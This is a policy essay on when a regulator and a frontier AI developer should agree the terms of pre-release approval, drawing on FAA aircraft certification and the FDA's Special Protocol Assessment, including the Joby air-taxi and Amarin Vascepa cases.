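# Regulatory approval of frontier AI models before release, and when the terms of approval are agreed

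## What a regulator signs off, and when

Under regulatory approval, a developer must get a government body's permission before releasing a frontier AI model or, in stricter versions, before training it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its day, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The regulator's formal permission is called sign-off, and a law that forbids release without it creates an approval regime. Governments have run such regimes for airliners, medicines and nuclear reactors for decades.

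A regulator signs off a product on a single day, but the terms of approval take shape over months or years. Somebody has to decide what the product must achieve, which tests will measure it and what result is good enough. A developer can build towards that result only if it learns it well before the tests. But a regulator that sets the result a year ahead risks choosing the wrong one.

### The calls for licensing in 2023

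The idea of prior approval for AI reached the US Senate in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and critic of the AI industry, asked senators for an "FDA-like regulatory regime", referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medicines in the United States (quoted in Carpenter and Ezell, *An FDA for AI?*, 2024). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified at the same hearing on 16 May. In written answers afterwards, he supported risk assessments before release and licensing of the kind common in safety-critical industries (quoted in *Certified Safe*, 2024). In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues developed the idea in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), describing a licence to deploy a frontier model widely and perhaps a second one to develop it. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. They thought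 licensing was right only for the highest-risk models, and warned that hasty rules could become fixed while people still understood the technology poorly. Political support later declined. By mid-2026, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from CSIS, a Washington think tank, the most demanding state bills had failed, and those that became law mostly required developers to write and publish their own safety plans.

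### The parts of an approval

An approval has six parts, and an example from aviation illustrates the first three. Under US rules, airliners must have emergency lighting that stays at the required brightness for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing, in the worst ambient conditions. Emergency lighting is the requirement, and the full set of requirements for a given application is the basis of approval. The 10 minutes are the criterion, the measurable result that counts as meeting the requirement. A timed test of the lighting unit would be a means of compliance, which is any test, analysis or inspection a developer uses to show that it has met a requirement.

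The fourth part is the finding, in which the regulator reviews the evidence and decides whether the product meets the criteria. The fifth sets conditions on where and how the developer may sell or run the product. The last sets rules for when a changed product needs another review.

*Certified Safe* applies all six to AI, mainly by copying type certification, the process by which the US Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft design. The regulator does most of the work on the basis, and the developer does most of the work on the test plan. The developer runs the tests, and the regulator repeats a sample of them with full access to the model. If the model passes, the developer receives a deployment card and instructions for continued safety. The card lists the permitted uses and makes every other use illegal. The instructions cover repeat evaluations, incident reports and inspections.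 If the model fails one requirement, the developer may narrow the planned use until that requirement no longer applies. Two approved models can therefore have very different permitted uses.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, separates the criteria for approval from the means of showing compliance. A public authority first sets an acceptable probability of failure (δ) and the range of disturbances (ε) over which the system must stay below that probability. The developer then uses statistical tools to test the system against δ. In a trial on a car's automatic emergency braking, the procedure produced a certificate with a defined scope and a stated trigger for recertification. Failure is easy to define for a braking system, which has one job, but the paper leaves general-purpose models as an open problem. The division of labour is still useful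 for them, because how much risk the public should bear is a political decision, while measuring that risk is a technical question on which the developer often knows more than the regulator.

### Approval and three things that resemble it

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The firm must test its product before it takes the next step, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may. Full approval differs from similar forms of regulation in that the product cannot advance if the government does nothing. A deadline for refusal weakens this safeguard. The US drug law of 1938 gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug, and Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962.

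Under a duty of notification, a developer must tell the government what it is doing but does not need permission to continue. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 imposed such a duty, requiring developers to report certain test results without giving anyone a veto over release. Notification can develop into approval. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a path in which companies first give notice of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment for each, and eventually might need permission to start. Official comparisons do not always distinguish these steps. One indicator in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of what countries do about AI risk, covers "approval, licensing or filing requirements" together, so a country can satisfy it by requiring developers to file documents, even if the government has no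 power to refuse permission.

Testing by agreement goes deeper than notification because government experts test the model themselves, but developers take part voluntarily. CSIS reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has such agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 calls on developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for testing before release. A bad result may embarrass a company or start a conversation with the White House, but the testing arrangement itself does not forbid release.

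Under a power to halt, unlike an approval requirement, a company may release its product unless the government acts to stop it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill was still in committee in September, and after that November's elections a law firm's briefing, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), called the scope and timing of any new AI law uncertain. News reports blur the distinction between halting and approval. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft with a power to "block" models, which could mean either that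 the government withholds permission or that it issues an order later.

*Certified Safe* goes too far in treating a regulator that can force a recall as effectively an approval regulator. A firm that fears a recall will behave more carefully before release. But a regulator with a halt power has to find the danger before it can act, probably with less evidence than a compulsory test would have given it, and perhaps only after people have used the model for weeks. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it run, no order will bring the copies back.

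### The life of a model

A law that requires permission before "release" has to define which event counts as release, because several could qualify for a frontier model. Training starts with a phase, usually lasting months, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. Developers save copies of the model during this phase, called checkpoints, and can test them. Shorter stages then turn the raw model into a usable assistant, and usually include training it to refuse dangerous requests. Refusal training is one of the model's safeguards, the measures that limit harmful use. Other safeguards are outside the model, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. The developer also writes a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

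The company's own staff often use the model first. A limited release to chosen partners may follow, then general release through a website or programming interface, and then updates, which can involve further training, changed safeguards or new tools. Anderljung and colleagues point out that internal use and small-scale testing blur the line between development and deployment, and that a company might never release some models widely, instead using them for valuable work in-house. An approval regime tied to general release would miss those models. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, the 30-day testing window in the June 2026 order is counted back from release to other partners, which comes before public launch.

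A drug regulator has an easier task, because the molecule it approves is the one tested in the trial and sold in the pharmacy. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI has an equally stable unit to approve, because the developer or a downstream customer can change what a model does by training it a little more or using a different harness.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a developer applies for approval of a new model on 1 January. The developer finishes training the model on 30 June, plans general release on 1 September and adds new tools on 1 December. The regulator worries about cyberattacks, so its draft criterion for approval is that the model completes a simulated network attack in fewer than 1 in 10 runs.

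| Date | What the two sides know | What they do not know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January: application | The planned design and computing power, the intended uses, and a forecast from earlier models | Whether the finished model will be able to carry out the attack at all |
| 30 June: training ends | The first success rates of the finished model | How far the classifiers, still under construction, will lower those rates |
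| 1 September: planned release | The success rate with the final safeguards and the release harness | What a large public will find that the testers missed |
| 1 December: new tools | The September results and three months of incident reports | The success rate with the new tools, until someone repeats the test |

The draft criterion of "fewer than 1 in 10" is less precise than it looks, and a regulator and a developer that agreed on nothing else in January would still have most of the argument ahead of them. If the model succeeds in 3 runs out of 50 in July, its 6 per cent success rate is apparently a pass. Yet a model whose true success rate was exactly 10 per cent would do that well or better by chance about one time in four. With 12 successes in 200 runs, also 6 per cent, that chance would fall to about one in thirty. The number of runs therefore matters almost as much as the pass mark,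 as do the length of each run, the harness, and whether the testers leave the safeguards on. A test with safeguards on measures what an ordinary user could do, whereas a test without them comes closer to measuring what a thief with a stolen copy could do.

By December the model's weights may be the same as in September, but a new tool for scanning networks could make the model better at the simulated attack. The developer and regulator may have agreed a predetermined change plan, which is a set of future changes that the regulator approves together with the original product, with tests for each. If the plan covers the new tool, the developer runs the listed test and goes ahead if the model passes. If there is no plan, or it does not cover the tool, the two sides first have to settle whether this is still the approved model.

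### Which parts to settle early

An early agreement is a recorded agreement on the basis, the criteria or the means of compliance, made before the evidence exists. It cannot include the finding, because the finding is a judgement on that evidence. Most conditions also have to wait for the evidence, since a regulator will want stricter ones for a model that passes narrowly. The parties could write the rules for later changes at application or as late as the week of sign-off.

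Agreeing the terms early appeals to the developer mostly because it saves money and time. Carpenter and Ezell observe that the main cost of an approval regime is the experiments before the decision, and a company that runs the wrong ones has to pay for another set. If the developer in the example knows in January that the test will run with safeguards off, it can plan its training accordingly while changes are still cheap. In return, it has to show the regulator its designs early and commit to a number based on its own forecast, which may be wrong.

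The regulator gains time to build tests and find people to run them. It also gets a pass mark set before either side knows the score, so neither can adjust it to fit. If the mark were still open in August, with a first result of 12 per cent and launch three weeks away, "fewer than 1 in 10" could easily become "fewer than 1 in 8". The regulator does risk agreeing to the wrong test. *Certified Safe* favours specific requirements but concedes that a very specific list can miss something important while giving an illusion of safety. In the example, the model might comfortably pass the simulated attack and turn out in July to be unusually good at something the January terms don't cover.

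Leaving the terms of approval open also has drawbacks. MeriTalk reports that five Democratic senators complained in August 2026 that the Trump administration restricted access to advanced models in an "ad hoc and unpredictable" way, and warned that customers might turn to Chinese models as a result. The senators offered no measurement of lost business, but a company planning a launch has obvious reasons to share their worry.

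A middle course is to agree early but include a reopening condition, a stated ground on which the regulator may depart from the agreement. In the example, the regulator might keep the right to revise the criterion if the model beats its January forecast by a stated margin. The narrower that ground is, the more the January agreement is worth to the developer. *Certified Safe* avoids some of the difficulty by having the developer and regulator agree later. They talk informally at the outset, then write the basis and the test plan during training, using what they learn from the checkpoints. In the example, they would finish both around the end of June.

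## Settling the requirements at application, as in aviation

Aviation settles the terms of approval earlier than *Certified Safe* proposes. When a company applies for a type certificate, most of the safety requirements it must meet are already published, and the version in force on that day normally applies. In aviation, the basis of approval is called the certification basis.

The first reason to settle the requirements early is financial, because an aircraft maker spends money for years before the regulator makes any finding. Joby Aviation is a Californian company developing an electric air taxi. Its *Shareholder Letter Q2 2022* (2022) put expected cash spending for that year at $320 million to $340 million. Joby was already installing test stands for its propeller blades and tilt actuators, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had accepted only three of its detailed test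 plans. A change in the requirements at that point could have forced Joby to redesign parts and build new rigs.

Setting the terms early also protects the company from the regulator. An official who can add a requirement late has great leverage over a firm that has already spent its money, and might use it for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as a week of bad headlines or a politician's dislike of the firm. If the law ties the requirements to the application date, the official needs a legally recognised reason to add more. AI developers have the same worry, since they cannot recover the cost of a training run if the regulator adds a new test afterwards.

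### From application to certificate

Under section 21.17 of the US aviation regulations (eCFR, *Designation of applicable regulations*), an applicant must meet the requirements in force on the date of application, plus any special conditions that the FAA adds. But noise and emissions standards have their own timing, and the application date governs unless "otherwise specified by the FAA", which on paper gives the agency a good deal of discretion. The applicant may also choose to follow a newer amendment, perhaps because it allows a lighter material, but must then accept any other amendment that the FAA finds directly related.

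This protection lasts only as long as the application, which is five years for a transport category aircraft (the class that includes airliners) and three for anything else, unless the applicant shows at the outset that it needs longer. A company that misses the deadline can apply afresh or ask for an extension. With an extension, it picks a new date for its requirements, no earlier than five (or three) years before the FAA issues the certificate. If an airliner maker applies in January 2020, gets an extension and receives its certificate in January 2027, the earliest date it can choose is January 2022, so it must meet whatever requirements the FAA brought into force in the first two years after it applied. A separate rule covers changes to an aircraft that the FAA has already approved, the route that Boeing took with the 737 MAX.

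Published requirements cannot cover every design. Under section 21.16, the FAA writes special conditions when a novel or unusual design feature makes the existing standards inadequate or inappropriate. GAO's *Electric Aircraft* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes one for an electric engine made by Safran. The FAA required the company to protect the high-voltage wiring between the engine's controller and its motor against stray discharges that could start a fire. Safran still had to meet all the ordinary engine standards that applied. By law, a special condition is meant to provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing regulations, and it applies at first only to the model for which the FAA wrote it. The special conditions in FAA's *Airworthiness standards*, written for a small aeroplane called the Javelin, would extend to another model only if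 the maker later added that model to the same certificate and it had the same novel feature.

Section 21.21 also allows a product to fall short of an airworthiness requirement if other factors provide an equivalent level of safety. For instance, an additional exit might compensate for an emergency exit that is smaller than the standard. The FAA has to agree that the design is as safe as one that meets the standard, and it can judge this because it knows what the exit is for and how quickly passengers have to get out.

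The FAA and the applicant record their decisions in issue papers, each of which sets out a question, the positions on it and the conclusion. Issue paper G-1 records the certification basis. Others can record the means of compliance, which take more negotiation because many modern requirements specify a result and leave the method open. An earlier GAO report explains that an applicant facing such a requirement can propose its own method or use an industry standard from a body such as ASTM International, and that FAA staff must review and accept the method.

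The applicant then writes certification plans, which list the tests for each part of the aircraft. Joby Aviation describes thousands of inspections, tests and analyses at this stage. It distinguishes its private trials from those done "for credit", which count towards approval. The stages overlap, so a company may be testing its propellers for credit while still negotiating over its batteries. The FAA verifies the results, partly through company employees authorised to act on its behalf, and its own pilots fly the aircraft.

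Before approving a design, the FAA must decide under section 21.21 whether it meets the certification basis. For an aircraft, the FAA must also find that no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe for its category. Early agreement therefore settles which requirements apply, but an aircraft that passes every agreed test could still be refused as unsafe.

The European Union's rules, also called Part 21, follow much the same sequence. Under point 21.B.70, the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues certification specifications, which are detailed technical standards. Unlike the FAA's airworthiness standards, they are not binding law in themselves. Under point 21.B.80, EASA selects from the specifications applicable on the application date and notifies the applicant of the resulting certification basis. The larger difference is that point 21.B.75 gives wider grounds for special conditions than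 the American rule does. EASA may prescribe one for a novel feature, for an unconventional use, or because experience with similar products or a newly identified hazard has shown that unsafe conditions may develop. A fault in one company's aircraft can therefore justify a new requirement for a competitor midway through its application.

### The electric air taxis

Electric air taxis were hard to fit into this system because they take off vertically, like helicopters, and cruise on wings, like aeroplanes. The FAA had defined a category for such aircraft, powered-lift, in 1997 but had never written airworthiness standards for it, which left two options. Under section 21.17(a), the FAA could treat an air taxi as a small aeroplane and add special conditions for whatever was new. Under section 21.17(b), it could treat the aircraft as a special class and assemble a certification basis from suitable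 parts of the standards for aeroplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers, or from other criteria that gave equivalent safety.

The FAA first chose the small-aeroplane route, and in 2020 Joby became the first air taxi company to sign a G-1 agreement on those terms. In spring 2022 the agency switched to the special class, so Joby had to negotiate another agreement even though it had kept its side of the first. Smart Cities Dive, a news site, dates the announcement of the switch to April, while Aviation Week (2022) dates it to May.

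The Department of Transportation's inspector general published an audit of the affair on 21 June 2023. It found that the FAA had made limited progress for more than four years in deciding which route to use, that its staff and managers had not agreed, and that the eventual change "caught industry by surprise". *DOT*, an article in FLYING magazine, gives more detail from the audit. One group at the FAA thought the aircraft fitted the 1997 definition. Another worried that there were no standards for powered-lift and preferred the aeroplane rules. Managers sided with the second group and in 2021 tried to remove the powered-lift category altogether. In a staff survey that year, respondents complained of "personal bias" in the decisions, and some were afraid to raise problems. The FAA reversed course in 2022, after a few changes among senior officials.

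Joby had therefore signed its certification basis with an agency whose experts disagreed about which rule applied. The FAA accepted all four of the inspector general's recommendations, including one for a process to manage such disagreements, but denied that its internal discussions had harmed the applicants' programmes.

According to FLYING, the FAA had to reissue the certification bases of Joby, Archer and the German company Lilium, but planned only minor changes to two others. Some applicants feared delays, and some thought a late start in the United States could also delay their launches elsewhere. According to AVweb's *With DOT Audit Ongoing, FAA Reverses On eVTOL Certification Criteria*, the FAA said when it announced the switch that the special class route would incorporate the small-aeroplane standards and cause no delay.

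For Joby, the first part of that assurance held up fairly well. It signed a revised G-1 in July 2022, two or three months after the announcement. It told shareholders that the vast majority of the rules in its certification basis were unchanged and that the FAA had accepted about three-quarters of its means of compliance under the new framework. Aviation Week reported that the revision led to no design changes and that Joby used it to widen the scope of the agreement. By February 2023, according to Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes Second Stage of Certification Process*, the company had finished the means-of-compliance stage. Joby had good reason to sound calm in front of investors, but the FAA could easily have contradicted it if it had not signed the revised G-1 or finished the stage.

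For well over a year after Joby signed in July, outsiders could still have persuaded the FAA to change the criteria, because special class criteria go out for public comment. The FAA published its proposal for Joby's aircraft on 8 November 2022 (FAA, *Airworthiness Criteria*, 2022). Within a week EASA had asked for more time to respond. The FAA issued the final criteria in 2024.

The switch also caused trouble in areas that a G-1 does not cover. Joby's agreement set requirements for the aircraft but did not settle whether it could carry paying passengers. Under the FAA's rules at the time, powered-lift aircraft could not carry passengers or cargo commercially, and civilian pilots had no practical way to gain the experience they needed for a licence. Joby's chief executive, JoeBen Bevirt, told Congress in March 2023 that the agency still had to provide operating rules for the class, which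 it had promised by the end of 2024. FAA technical staff told the auditors that the agency would have been on schedule if it had finished a rule on commercial powered-lift flights that it began in 2017.

In 2022, Joby aimed to start its air taxi service in 2024. In March 2026, it expected FAA pilots to begin their test flights later that year (Joby Aviation, 2026). AVweb's *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* reports that in November 2026 the company still had no type certificate and was planning its first US passenger flights for 2027. It planned pilot training and more of its own test flights for the first half of 2027, before the FAA's flights could begin.

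The dates do not support blaming the 2022 switch for the whole delay. Joby replaced its certification basis within months and had its means of compliance by early 2023. Much of the time since has gone on test plans and testing. Asianet Newsable's *JOBY Stock Rises After Hours On Q3 Revenue Beat, Advances Final Stages* reports that, by the company's own count, Joby had done 83 per cent of its work on the testing stage as of 30 October 2026, and the FAA had done 78 per cent of its own. The 2024 target may have been optimistic. FAA officials told GAO that some applicants had unrealistic expectations of the timetable, though as the other party to the dispute they would be inclined to think so.

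Other manufacturers have waited longer than Joby for a certification basis. GAO found that by March 2026 the FAA had issued special class criteria for 2 of 14 air taxi projects and special conditions for 4 of the 10 electric projects on the ordinary route. (These groups add up to 24 projects, but GAO gives a total of 23.) One manufacturer complained that the FAA has no standard timeline for providing a G-1, which makes it hard for companies to plan. Section 21.17 automatically fixes the published requirements on the day of application, but a company with a novel product may wait years to learn what other requirements it must meet.

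FAA officials and one manufacturer told GAO that some new companies apply too early because they want a G-1 as a milestone to show investors. An AI regulator that signed early agreements could expect start-ups raising money to do the same.

The signed 2020 agreement did not prevent the switch, but Joby kept most of its requirements because they came from long-standing FAA standards for small aeroplanes, engines and propellers, which the FAA could reuse under either route. A developer whose requirements existed only in its agreement with the regulator would have had much less to rely on.

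### The invented model under aviation's rules

Suppose the AI regulator in the invented example has copied aviation's procedure and already published a requirement on cyberattacks. The developer again applies on 1 January and plans to release its model on 1 September.

| Matter | When the two sides could settle it | Aviation's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 success in 10 on the simulated network attack, over 200 runs with safeguards off | 1 January | A published requirement with an accepted means of compliance |
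| Many copies of the model working together for days, which the developer already plans to offer | January or February | A special condition for a declared novel feature |
| An unexpected skill that testers find in the finished model | July | A special condition, if the law's wording allows one |
| A 12 per cent success rate, offset by limits on who may use the model | August | A finding of equivalent safety |
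| Whether the model may go out | Just before 1 September | The final finding |

The two sides can settle the first row on the day of application because the regulator can make the choices it depends on without knowing anything about the finished model. They can fix the simulated network, the harness, the number of runs and the pass mark, if somebody has built the simulation by then. In January they could also fix requirements for the company itself, such as how it guards the model's weights against theft and how soon it reports incidents.

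The cooperating copies resemble Safran's wiring. The developer knows the feature is new, the regulator can see that testing a single copy would miss it, and both have months to write an extra test. A law requiring developers to declare such features in the application would help, because a regulator cannot write a condition for a feature it first hears about in August.

An unplanned skill is a harder case. The American rule allows a special condition for a novel or unusual *design feature*, and the developer's lawyers could argue in July that nobody designed this one. The European wording fits better because it includes newly identified hazards. A law for AI could avoid the dispute by naming unexpected capabilities as a ground for special conditions, which would make them a reopening condition in the early agreement. Without that provision, the regulator would have to rely on something like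 aviation's general ban on unsafe features, and the developer would learn of the problem only at the final finding.

The developer might also miss the threshold and ask for a finding of equivalent safety. Suppose its model succeeds in 24 of 200 runs, or 12 per cent, and the developer offers to let only vetted security firms use the model for network tasks. Whether that restriction makes up for the extra 2 percentage points depends on how much harm the regulator meant to prevent with "fewer than 1 in 10". If the regulator chose that limit because it was a round number, nobody can judge whether the restriction is equivalent.

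Aviation's time limits would need to be shorter for AI. Suppose an AI application is valid for nine months and the release slips from 1 September to 1 December. Under a copy of aviation's extension rule, the developer could choose the requirements in force on any date from 1 March onwards. It would have to meet an amendment that took effect in February, but could ignore one from April. The rule seems fair to both sides and is probably the part of section 21.17 that would transfer most easily.

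### When most of the product is novel

All this assumed that the regulator had a published requirement on cyberattacks. The main objection to copying aviation is that the FAA has settled its requirements over decades, while a regulator of frontier AI would have very few to apply on the day a company files, so freezing them on 1 January would do little for a developer.

Air taxis seem to be unusual among the projects the FAA certifies. According to GAO, 23 of the 16,788 certification projects the FAA has received since 2018 involve electric propulsion, or about 1 in 730. Other projects also have novel features, so this figure understates how much novelty the agency handles. Still, the FAA can give an electric engine special attention partly because most of its projects are familiar. An AI regulator would not have a majority of familiar projects, because it would review only frontier models.

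Supporters of the aviation approach can reply that special conditions exist for this purpose, and that the special class also provides a route for products that fit no category. They can add that later approvals build on earlier ones. FAA officials told GAO that the first electric projects had taken a lot of effort but that they expected later ones to be easier. In July 2025 the FAA published guidelines for certifying powered-lift aircraft, and it is considering permanent standards for air taxis based on what it learns from the current projects. An AI regulator could likewise write conditions for the first few models and turn the conditions that worked into general requirements.

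The reply is sound as an account of procedure. A special condition lets a regulator add a requirement for one product, on a stated ground, without changing the rest of the certification basis. This is better for the developer than an official with an open mandate, and it serves the public better than a fixed list would.

The aviation precedent is a much weaker guide to what the conditions would contain. The FAA writes a special condition to match a level of safety that its regulations already establish. When it asked Safran to guard against electrical fires, it could draw on long experience of how dangerous an engine fire is and how rare it ought to be. No regulation establishes how much help with a cyberattack a model may give, so an AI regulator would have no existing level to match and would have to choose the acceptable risk itself. *Bounding the Black Box* assigns that decision to a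 public authority before any testing begins. If the regulator made it inside one company's special condition, it would be setting national policy in a negotiation with a single applicant.

Some requirements for AI could come from existing rules and practices in other fields, as Joby's came from the standards for small aeroplanes. Computer security has established practices for protecting valuable files, and many industries have rules for reporting incidents. But regulators would have the least to borrow for the tests for dangerous capabilities, which are the main reason for wanting approval.

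The reply also has a problem with timing. GAO's count of electric projects begins in 2018, the guidelines came seven years later, in 2025, and most of the air taxi projects still had no criteria of their own in 2026. The developer in the example has eight months from application to planned release. A regulator working at the FAA's pace would still be drafting the first special condition when the developer was training a later generation of models, and conditions written for one generation might not suit the next.

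A workable version of aviation's approach would therefore be narrower than the original. The regulator would publish whatever tests it had and freeze them for each applicant on the day of application. The FAA has no deadline for issuing special conditions, but this regulator would need one for the features a developer has declared. The developer in the example would then know in January how the regulator will judge the network attack, and by a fixed date in the spring what else it must do about the cooperating copies. It would have no such assurance about anything the testers discover in July.

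## Agreeing the trials early and judging the results later, as in medicine

A drug company gets less certainty in advance than an aircraft maker does. Before a large trial, the company can agree with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on how to run the trial and what to measure. The FDA decides whether the drug's benefits justify its risks after it sees the results.

If a company and its regulator name a trial's main outcome, called the primary endpoint, before anyone has seen the data, neither can choose it to suit the result. Suppose a company tests a useless drug and measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 1 in 20 chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance that at least one will look like a success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A company that chose its main outcome afterwards could therefore present many useless drugs as successes. A regulator with the same freedom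 could reject a good drug by choosing the outcome on which it did worst.

Drug regulators wait for the results before deciding on approval because a trial can reveal things nobody planned to measure. A drug might lower blood pressure as the company hoped and also damage the liver of 1 patient in 500. Whether that is acceptable depends on how ill the patients are and what other treatments they have. An AI regulator would have similar reasons to wait for the results.

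### From the first trial to the decision

A company first tests a new drug on animals. Before giving it to people in the United States, the company must get investigational status from the FDA by filing an investigational new drug application. It can ask to meet the agency before filing.

Human trials come in three phases. As Carpenter and Ezell describe them, phase 1 tests for basic toxicity in people who do not have the disease, and phases 2 and 3 test safety and effectiveness in people who do. Phase 3 trials are normally the largest, so the company exposes large numbers of people to the drug only after smaller trials have gone well. The FDA sees the results on roughly the same schedule as the company, though in less detail.

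Between phases 2 and 3, the company and the regulator can hold an end-of-phase 2 meeting. By then the company knows something about the right dose and how patients respond to it, and it can discuss the design of the large trials before paying for them.

After phase 3, the company submits a new drug application, a file of trial results and manufacturing data. The FDA checks that the file is complete enough to review, then decides whether the evidence as a whole meets the legal standard for approval. After approval, it can still order further trials, require changes to the label or take the drug off the market. Companies are often slow to carry out those later trials. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of 85 commitments to follow-up research on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of them. An AI regulator that approved a model on condition of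 later tests could face the same delays.

### The Special Protocol Assessment

A company that wants a firmer commitment than advice at a meeting can ask the FDA for a Special Protocol Assessment, a procedure that Congress wrote into law in 1997. A protocol is the written plan of a trial. According to the FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), the procedure is mainly for trials that will provide the primary evidence that a drug works, but companies can also use it for some animal studies and shelf-life tests.

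The company normally has to discuss the trial with the FDA at a meeting before it sends the complete protocol, its reasons for the design and a list of specific questions. It must send these before it starts screening patients, because early results could influence an agreement made later. The FDA aims to complete 90 per cent of its reviews within 45 days. If the company submits a revised protocol during the review without being asked, the agency treats the first request as withdrawn and starts another 45-day period.

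An agreement covers the features that determine whether the trial can count as evidence, including who may enter it, the dose, the endpoints and the planned analysis. The company must specify how it will handle missing data and any early look at the results. The agreement does not cover every detail of the protocol, or whether one trial will be enough for approval. The procedure is voluntary, and if the FDA refuses to agree, the company may run the trial anyway and submit the results.

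Once testing begins, the law allows the agreement to change only if the company consents in writing or the head of the FDA's reviewing division decides that a "substantial scientific issue", one crucial to judging whether the drug is safe or works, has emerged since testing began. The FDA gives four examples of such issues but does not treat the list as complete: data that cast doubt on the clinical relevance of the endpoint, safety concerns about the drug or its class, a major shift in how doctors diagnose or treat the disease, and false or missing information in the company's request. The FDA can also rescind the agreement if the company departs from the protocol.

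Before rescinding, the division writes to the company with its reasons and offers a meeting. The company can have another meeting after the decision and then appeal within the agency.

The FDA's drug centre rescinded fewer than 1 per cent of the more than 1,000 agreements it made between 1997 and 2016. That figure offers limited reassurance to a company with a promising drug, because it covers every kind of qualifying study, including the many trials that do not succeed, and rescission does the most damage after a trial has succeeded. Even a company that follows its protocol and gets the result it wanted is not guaranteed approval, because the FDA still judges the whole application.

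### Amarin's ANCHOR trial

The drug company Amarin makes Vascepa, a purified fish-oil product that lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. In July 2012 the FDA approved it for people with very high triglycerides (500 milligrams per decilitre or more), mainly to reduce the risk of pancreatitis. Amarin also wanted to sell it to people who took statins for their cholesterol but still had triglycerides between 200 and 499, a larger group of patients according to FDAnews' *Amarin Loses Latest Appeal for Vascepa SPA*.

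Doctors treat these patients mainly to prevent heart attacks and other cardiovascular events. A trial that counts such events takes years, so Amarin and the FDA agreed on a trial called ANCHOR that would measure triglycerides instead. Triglycerides were a surrogate endpoint, a result that researchers can measure early and expect to predict the one patients care about. Amarin was also running a longer trial, REDUCE-IT, to count cardiovascular events.

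In 2011 Amarin announced that Vascepa had met the primary endpoint of the ANCHOR trial (BioCentury, *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient*, 2013). The company applied for approval of the new use in February 2013, after enrolling half the patients for the REDUCE-IT trial.

By then researchers had begun to doubt the surrogate. As director of the responsible FDA office, Rosebraugh gave the history under oath in *Declaration of Curtis Rosebraugh* (2015). In March 2010, researchers on the ACCORD-Lipid trial reported that adding the drug fenofibrate to a statin had not significantly reduced cardiovascular events. Researchers stopped AIM-HIGH, a trial of niacin in 3,414 patients, early because the drug was not helping, and published the results in December 2011. In March 2013, researchers presented the results of HPS2-THRIVE, a trial of 25,673 patients in which niacin again brought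 no benefit. In each trial the drug had lowered triglycerides. According to Camargo's *Examining the Amarin VASCEPA Saga* (2015), a consultancy's account of the case, all three sets of results came out after the FDA and Amarin had made their agreement.

On 16 October 2013, the FDA asked a panel of outside experts whether it should approve the new use before REDUCE-IT was complete. They voted 9 to 2 against. The agency rescinded the ANCHOR agreement within two weeks. In January 2014, BioCentury's *FDA declines to reinstate Vascepa SPA* (2014) reported that the division responsible would not reinstate the agreement. Two higher levels of the FDA later upheld that decision. The agency then declined to approve the new use, but told Amarin that REDUCE-IT might provide the missing evidence.

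In its *Complaint*, filed in a lawsuit in May 2015, Amarin pointed out that the FDA did not dispute the success of ANCHOR. It argued that the failed trials had tested other drugs, and that Vascepa's active ingredient might help the heart in ways unrelated to triglycerides. The argument was plausible, but it also weakened ANCHOR as evidence, because a trial that measured triglycerides could not show that Vascepa protected the heart by some other route. Amarin also conceded that nobody had definitive evidence that lowering triglycerides in these patients reduced their cardiovascular risk.

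Rosebraugh pointed to the same gap in a Japanese trial called JELIS. Patients who took Vascepa's active ingredient with a statin had 19 per cent fewer major coronary events than those on a statin alone, but their triglycerides were only about 5 per cent lower. He thought the small difference in triglycerides might not explain the benefit. He also had doubts about the benefit itself, partly because patients and doctors knew who was taking the drug.

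REDUCE-IT ended in 2018 and showed that Amarin had been right about Vascepa, though the FDA had also been right to distrust lower triglycerides as evidence that a drug prevents heart disease. Patients on Vascepa had been about a quarter less likely to have a major cardiovascular event than those on a placebo. In December 2019 the FDA approved the drug for reducing that risk in certain patients.

The agency's timing is easier to criticise. It held a public meeting about ACCORD-Lipid in May 2011, more than two years before it rescinded the agreement. It had some reason to wait, because two more trials were under way, and it let makers of competing drugs keep similar approvals until those trials finished. But Amarin spent that time preparing an application based on an endpoint that the FDA was coming to doubt. In its 2018 guidance, the agency committed to telling companies about such problems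 as early as possible.

The rescission might also have kept Amarin from collecting the better evidence. Herper (2013), a journalist, describes how investors, after the panel's vote, urged Amarin to save money by stopping REDUCE-IT, and the chief executive at first declined to rule it out.

Doctors could already lawfully prescribe Vascepa for the unapproved use. In August 2015, Engelmayer (2015) ruled in *Amarin Pharma, Inc. et al v. United States Food & Drug Administration* that Amarin could promote that use to them with truthful statements. The two sides settled the following March. A refusal therefore has limited force when the product is already on sale for another use. The deployment card in *Certified Safe* would avoid that problem.

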